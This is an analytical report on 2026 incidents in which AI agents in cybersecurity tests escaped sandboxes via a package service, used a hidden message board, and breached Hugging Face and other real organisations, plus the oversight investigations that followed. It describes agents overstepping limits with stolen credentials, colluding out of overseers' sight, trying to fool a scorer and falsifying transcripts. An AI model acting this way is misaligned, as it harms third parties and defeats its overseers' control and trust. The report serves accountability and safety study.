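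Hugging Face gave the first public account of the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said an autonomous AI agent had entered part of its production systems over a weekend and obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It did not yet know which model the agent ran on. It had closed the flaws the agent used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

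OpenAI first responded as a customer, asking Hugging Face on 17 July whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research network, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about cancelling the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because its intruder had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

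### OpenAI's post of 21 July

The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", except that agents could install packages through a service OpenAI hosted. The models had found a zero-day vulnerability in that service and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI called these findings preliminary.

The post also credits OpenAI's security team with discovering "this anomalous activity internally". Because the sentence follows a description of the break-in at Hugging Face, a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had noticed the break-in. But the alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network and came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

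Reuters soon reported, in a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Reuters*, that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told. OpenAI said the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them when asked, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The sequence of events that OpenAI published in August largely matches Reuters' account.

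### The updates of 28 and 29 July

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), reproduces the timeline's summary and asks why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, largely from logs left on a rented sandbox that the agents had used as a base. It concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym.

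This was strong evidence about what happened at Hugging Face, because the company held the logs. Hugging Face had to rely on OpenAI's post for what had happened inside OpenAI's environment.

OpenAI published its own account the following day, in seven bullet points. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts this with Hugging Face's 23 pages. OpenAI identified the package service as JFrog's Artifactory. It said the unnamed model in its first post was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services.

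In the update, OpenAI also changed its wording about isolation, writing that the environment "did not provide the models with direct Internet access". This is a narrower claim than "highly isolated". The word "direct" matters because the agents could use the package service, which had internet access. OpenAI put the update above the original post and left the earlier sentence unchanged.

The same update reported no other activity as severe as the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI presumably meant activity at outside companies, because its responders had just begun rebuilding one of its own research clusters after agents gained full administrator control there.

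On 29 July OpenAI added that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its findings, and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. The cause of the sandbox failure was still unclear. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* asked why OpenAI mentioned one zero-day in the package service when JFrog mentioned several.

### The Black Hat talk of 5 August

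OpenAI's Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace gave a fuller account at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They said the July escape was not the first. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory since May, and had first used it to reach the internet on 26 May. By early July the agents had taken over Artifactory, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it.

OpenAI repaired the service, believed it had solved the problem and resumed work, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Within days the agents had found another way to exchange notes and were again using Artifactory to reach the internet.

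*OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (noze, 2026) notes that neither company had mentioned the agents' message board in its written accounts. Hugging Face may not have known about it, but on 20 July, the day before its first post, OpenAI had disabled hundreds of Artifactory repositories that agents were using for messages.

Press reports of the talk disagreed about when the agents took over Artifactory. The Register gave 26 June, while SC Media gave 4 to 6 July. According to OpenAI's later report, the agents gained control on 26 June and OpenAI's responders discovered it on 5 July, which may explain the difference.

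### The technical report of 26 August

OpenAI published a 38-page report that traced the events back to spring. According to its table of events, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. In late May an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

Also in May, agents in other runs used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create content on the company's site. Those runs were allowed to use the web through a filtered cache, so the agents had not escaped, but they had used other people's accounts six weeks before the July intrusion. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the two incidents.

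Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

It continued until Artifactory failed on 4 July. On 5 July responders found a user account and plugins that the agents had installed, and realised that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it, revoked the credential that the sandboxes had shared and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, according to the report's timestamps.

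| What happened | When | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through the package service | 26 May | 5 August |
| An internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Late May | 26 August |
| Staff let a run continue after a security alert | 27 June | 26 August |
| Responders found that agents had taken over the package service | 5 July | 5 August |
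| OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart.

### How isolated was the environment?

OpenAI's first post did name the exception through which the agents got out. A careful reader on 21 July could have worked out that the sandboxes were connected to a service with internet access. But the post described the connection as an ability to install packages, and in practice the agents could do much more with it.

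Many sandboxes used the same service and the same credential, and that credential let agents write files as well as download them. According to OpenAI's report, the agents built their first message board without exploiting any vulnerability. This was a misconfiguration, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate but gave them permissions that let them communicate. Reaching the internet through a flaw in Artifactory was an escape, because the sandbox depended on Artifactory to control its traffic.

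The containers also failed. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, as designed, but the agent got around them through Artifactory, which was less protected. noze argues that when an isolated network has only one permitted route out, its isolation depends entirely on the service that provides that route.

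Repairing a known flaw did not restore the isolation either. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". The system can only have been patched against known flaws, because agents were out again by 8 July using a different one. JFrog also notes that OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory and had left an upload credential within the agents' reach.

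OpenAI's settings may have contributed in another way. ToolsLib (2026) reports that, according to JFrog's release notes, the flaws could combine into a critical attack if the operator allows anonymous access, which is off by default. OpenAI's report mentions parts of Artifactory that agents could read anonymously, but not whether OpenAI had changed that default.

OpenAI wrote in August that it had "tested and validated this sandbox" before the incident, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released with the report. The summary does not give the tester, date or method. Even a serious test might have missed the flaws. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), far more than any ordinary security review uses.

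The agents also had unusual reasons to keep trying. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That is a fair account of why the agents attacked the boundary, but it does little to excuse the boundary's weakness, since OpenAI built the environment to hold models it was asking to break into software.

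A heading in the August report still says such tests took place "in a secure environment", but the events listed under later headings contradict this. The phrase "no direct internet access" is more accurate for these runs, but blocking direct access was never enough to keep the agents off the internet.

### Modal's sandbox and its customer's application

The rented sandbox that the agents used as a base ran on Modal, a cloud provider of computing power and sandboxes. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026) that a customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way". Early coverage had treated Modal as a second victim. On 29 July Hugging Face amended its timeline to agree with Bubna's account.

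Modal said in a statement that the customer's application existed to compile and run code that strangers submitted. The agents ran their code inside the customer's container, within Modal's normal isolation boundary, and no other customer's work was affected. Modal added that sandboxes are not open to unauthenticated traffic by default.

Modal's isolation did not fail here, because the agents stayed inside the customer's container. A sandbox provider promises to stop code in one customer's container from reaching the host or other customers. It cannot promise that the customer will be careful about whose code gets in. This customer had in effect let anyone run code in the container, and the agents did so, taking fuller control of the application than its owner presumably intended.

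In Prasakis's terms, Modal's south boundary held, on the available evidence, but its north boundary was open. Code in the container could contact outside systems, which made it a useful base for attacking Hugging Face. The claim that Modal's isolation held is therefore compatible with an attack on a third party from inside a Modal sandbox. Modal offers controls for outgoing traffic and advises customers to use them.

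The evidence for Modal's claim is mostly the company's own assurance, which OpenAI's report quotes. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face describes any access to the underlying platform. Both had logs of what the agents did on Modal, so a break-out would have been hard for Modal to hide.

### Did OpenAI disclose quickly and fully?

OpenAI can make a good case that it acted quickly, if its response is measured from 20 July. It took public responsibility one day after making the connection, before it understood the details, and published a long report 44 days after the intrusion ended. It also reported the June flaw to JFrog within a day of finding the compromise. Some of what it volunteered was embarrassing, especially the 27 June decision, which no outsider could have discovered.

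The delay in disclosure could also be measured from 5 July, when OpenAI learned that agents had taken over the package service. Its 21 July post described an escape through the same service but didn't mention the earlier compromise, which the public learned about 15 days later. OpenAI may have wanted to understand how the two events were related first, and it had labelled the post preliminary. But one sentence about the earlier compromise would have changed how readers understood "highly isolated".

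Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, objects that the August report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, contains no code and leaves out the messages between agents that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. The complaint about the messages is overstated, because the report quotes an early one and the summary that OpenAI published the same day quotes many more. The missing instructions are more serious, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the sandbox.

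Other omissions matter more for judging the isolation claim. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, or what the internal team did with its observations in May. METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings.

The two August documents also differ on how much blame OpenAI accepts. According to the technical report, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but according to the summary, they "should have".

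### The promised repairs

In the July post, OpenAI promised strict controls on its infrastructure, "at the cost of research velocity", and better protection and monitoring during tests. By late August, its list of measures was longer and more specific.

| Repair | State on 26 August, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Take the package service away from the research sandboxes | Done |
| Run high-risk code in virtual machines | Required in the affected research environment since about 20 July |
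| Block indirect as well as direct internet access for high-risk runs | Controls built; wider restrictions still under way |
| Attack the sandboxes continuously with OpenAI's own models | In development |
| Monitor the models' written reasoning | Required for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Stop runs after serious alerts | Staff expected to pause within 30 minutes unless they can show a false alarm; automatic shutdown in development |
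| Settle who can stop a run or approve a restart | Rules in preparation |

The move to virtual machines brings OpenAI into line with what AWS and Google had been telling their own customers about containers for years.

Outside evidence supports only part of this. JFrog confirms that it released fixes for the Artifactory flaws, and public vulnerability records credit OpenAI's researchers with finding eight of the nine flaws that noze lists. Those fixes protect other companies that use Artifactory, whatever OpenAI does with its own sandboxes.

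OpenAI also announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said it had "incurred great cost", and cites outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing OpenAI used to investigate. TechSpot adds that OpenAI had paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and that some of this research had resumed under tighter controls.

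The costly pause suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but the press learned of the pause from OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI says it attacked its own research environments during those two weeks to test them. It names CrowdStrike as an adviser on the investigation and improvements, but does not name an outside tester of the new sandboxes.

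OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but an earlier warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders understood much of what they were seeing, but the run continued. The 30-minute rule addresses this failure to act more directly. Because the June alert was genuine, the responders would have had to stop the run, but only if OpenAI had classed network-scanning alerts as severe enough for the rule to apply.

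## Outside investigators inside AI companies: METR, Redwood Research and the embedded assessors

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI released its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a second account by three outsiders who had worked in OpenAI's offices. Anyone can read the code of Claude Code's sandbox or attack a copy of Chrome on their own computer, but outsiders can check claims about a company's internal test environment only if the company lets them in, and the company then sets most of the terms.

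### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI said its models were responsible for the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to systematically record cases in which agents act against people's intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under the proposal, independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth. METR had documented 44 such incidents in a May report on four companies.

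In a full investigation under this proposal, investigators would first establish what the agents did, how they reasoned and which safeguards were active. They would then look for the root cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would remove it. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

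The next day METR agreed to a narrower investigation with OpenAI.

| Access METR said investigators need | Access they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
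| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retrain a model without parts of its data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had shut down the internal model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The shutdown was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the agents under slightly different conditions to learn what had triggered their behavior.

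### The terms of the August investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They took no payment, but they had free use of about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

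OpenAI chose the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together.

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, although OpenAI stood to gain from a yes, which would move some of the blame to the test. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs in ExploitGym cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the investigators found that agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks.

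Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the authors made changes in response. They kept the right to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and wrote that it had not, apart from the redactions they pointed out, one of which concerned how the internal model was trained. OpenAI let them publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred.

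METR had accepted tighter terms for its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test before METR could publish it (METR, 2026).

### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not previously published these figures.

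METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder, like most early coverage, had reported that they were trying to steal solutions to the test. Many of the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check.

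OpenAI's report traced the first message board to permissions that let agents write files to the package service. But according to METR, agents could use the main July board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, because the service was not designed to keep users' activity separate. The July board looks more like a scope gap than a misconfiguration. Stricter permissions alone would probably not have kept the agents apart, which supports OpenAI's later decision to remove the service from its research sandboxes.

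METR's investigators also found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those studied. All the cases they found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. This matters because companies often use transcripts to decide whether an agent escaped its sandbox, and these agents had learned to break out of their containers and then alter the transcripts.

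The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, they had nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They estimated from the results that their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

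NCC Group's consultants had no comparable check when they reviewed Amazon's Nitro System. But METR's check was possible only because OpenAI extended the visit. Under the original two-day plan, METR would have based its public conclusions on the 285 transcripts OpenAI had picked.

### What they did not check

The agreement excluded most of what a reader would need to judge the sandbox. The investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, how OpenAI had handled the incident or whether its repairs would help. They did not examine the message boards that agents had used since May or the further compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the question of whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

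METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI drew on their work for its report, and the two reports appeared on the same day, so a reader could easily take theirs as an endorsement of OpenAI's. Neither METR nor Redwood supports OpenAI's statement that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the incident.

Agents may also have tampered with some of the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines it ran on. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had edited or deleted messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

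The analysis was a larger weakness. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so three people could read only a tiny part of them. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive.

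In its report, METR acknowledges it cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled the investigators. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records. METR says that no team could have done the work in six days without AI, which is surely right. With more people and time, the investigators could have checked more of it by hand.

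### Was the investigation independent?

Critics of the arrangement pointed out that OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, agreed the questions, could edit the result and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Some contrasted it with official investigations of transport accidents, where the company involved cannot decline to take part.

The report concedes part of this in a footnote. According to the footnote, METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the knowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions. The report stands by its substantive conclusions.

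The footnote is more troubling than OpenAI's right to redact, because the authors could tell readers about a redaction, but nobody outside can see where they softened a sentence or left out a criticism. But they didn't have to disclose the problem, and the report's own account of its limits gave critics most of what they needed to attack it.

Their defence is that OpenAI voluntarily brought them into a live investigation, answered their questions and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have controlled the published results, since few companies would choose to reveal that hundreds of their agents had joined a criminal break-in after recognising that it was out of bounds.

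The report is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because the investigators saw most of the raw records and checked whether they were complete. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, because the agreement excluded questions about it. OpenAI had the most to lose from those questions.

The investigators also depended on staff who would speak frankly. One such employee, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact during the investigation. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety researchers. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work closely with outside organisations. They are in a dispute with their former employer, so this is one side's account. If they are right, the next investigators may learn less from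 interviews than METR did.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

By September some evaluators were asking to be based permanently inside the companies. One was Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

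Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent of the company they evaluate, meaning they hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. If operational dependence includes relying on a company for access to its models, hardly any evaluator could meet this standard.

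The terms go well beyond those of the August investigation. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company cannot block publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

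Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. The daily work may well be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that a useful evaluation depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

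METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an early indication in November of how redaction works in practice. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

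### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for such work, which include giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay resembles coordinated disclosure and is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company's public claim was false.

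In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments:

- Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
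- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that of an employee.

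| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Transcripts, a copy of the message board, GPT-5.6 Sol and some researchers | Laptops, offices and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | Narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
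| Power to block publication | None beyond redaction | None | Bars results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Payment | None; about $400,000 of free model use | None, under METR's standard policy | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What readers learn about limits | Whether OpenAI removed anything important | Whether METR thinks a redaction was justified | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how redactions affected the conclusions |

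The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

Apollo's terms are better on this point because its assignment includes the behaviour of models used inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

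The rules on talking to employees drew particular criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet for such work, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

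These limits would have mattered in July, when people who knew about the message board had not told the colleagues deciding whether to restart OpenAI's tests. An assessor who could speak only to approved staff about an agreed subject might easily have missed it too.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and objected to Apollo's publicity while the two sides were still talking.

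Both statements could be true if OpenAI intended to widen the access later. But Apollo's published assignment is to assess whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use, and it could not determine that from records of one part of one model's training. The dispute suggests that the right to discuss such limits is worth having, since the public learned of the problem within three weeks of the announcement rather than from the final report.

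### Nobody has been assigned to test the sandbox

None of these assignments involves trying to break out of a company's sandbox or reviewing how the company configured it. The evaluators mostly study how models behave. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitoring comes closest, because monitoring should raise an alarm when an agent reaches something it shouldn't. On 27 June, however, the agents' run continued even though the alarm worked.

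METR's access at Anthropic may include the sandboxes, since its assignment covers the company's incidents and safety practices as well as its models. The assignments at OpenAI are narrower and so less likely to include them. Testing a sandbox takes different skills from testing a model, so a security firm might be a better choice than any of the four assessors.

An evaluator could still learn a lot without attacking anything. For example, someone with access to OpenAI's records could probably find out in an afternoon who validated its sandbox before July and how they did it.

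## The Irregular test environment: "no internet access" that was not checked

By July 2026, AI models had broken into the systems of several real organisations while taking security tests built by the firm Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed for about six months. A simple check of the connections could have exposed the problem before the first test.

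### What AI companies hired Irregular to do

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Before releasing a model, these clients hire Irregular to measure how well the model can attack computer systems.

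Irregular builds simulated company networks for this. The model usually does a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. As in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, the models run without their usual filters against such attacks, so the test environment is the main protection for outsiders.

In Anthropic's case, Irregular built the environment and Anthropic wrote the prompt that described it, so the claim of isolation came from a company that did not control the network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither knew about. These are different faults, because a misunderstanding suggests that one side may have thought internet access was intended.

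Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is ambiguous in the same way. The company writes that it made internet access available unintentionally, but also that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. It promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup with customers, which would mainly help prevent misunderstandings. The public accounts do not establish whether a misunderstanding was the cause.

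### What the AI companies disclosed

Anthropic was the first to disclose, reporting three incidents on 30 July. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, and took credentials and several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. The software ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

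Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on 4 August. It wrote that a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet and that its model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. OpenAI stressed that the incident was neither a sophisticated escape nor a zero-day.

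Meta gave much less detail. In The New York Times' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, it said that its models had similarly breached another organisation during Irregular's testing, and it promised a full retrospective. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by the testing firm.

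Google confirmed its own case only in September. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2026), Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. It guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public repository at the other two. Google said that in each case the model stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to a real company.

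| Company | When it went public | Models | What they entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July and 9 September | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, a research model and an early Opus 4.6 | Real systems in four separate incidents |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Not named | One website |
| Meta | Early August | Muse Spark 1.1 | One organisation |
| Google | September | Gemini | Three companies |

Adding up the last column would probably count some victims twice. Irregular says models from a few of its customers attacked the same real domain. Anthropic found supporting evidence in its transcripts, where Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the victim's system that other AI models had apparently left behind.

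### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's spokesperson emphasised that the incidents did not involve a sandbox escape or "a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The spokesperson is right that there was no sandbox escape. Some of the models took an indirect route through other machines in the exercise, but that route was open, so this was a misconfiguration. But this is a poor defence of a testing firm, because a model that has to escape at least faces some obstacle.

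The second part is only partly right. Anthropic agrees that its models used basic techniques against their victims, but it also says Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths" to publish its software. The Record points out this contrast.

Later in August, Irregular published its own account, which focuses on the exercise whose fictional company shared a name with a real domain. Irregular normally checks such names in advance but missed this one. It says models went wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It describes the companies' disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same cause and came from one evaluation scenario.

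Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in this account, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He had several objections:

- Irregular treats a shared cause as if it made several incidents into one, and never gives a total.
- It offers three explanations for the clash of names: human oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after a test is designed. Its proposed remedy of rechecking names continuously would directly address only the last.
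- It says it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems, but its customers are the AI companies. The organisations that the models attacked are not its customers.
- An outside reader cannot test anything in the post.

The missing total is the most serious of these. Irregular may have owed its customers the chance to disclose first, but it could have given a number without naming anyone. It had declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected. In August it wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google confirmed its own case the following month. The August account was therefore incomplete, unless Irregular considered Google's case unrelated.

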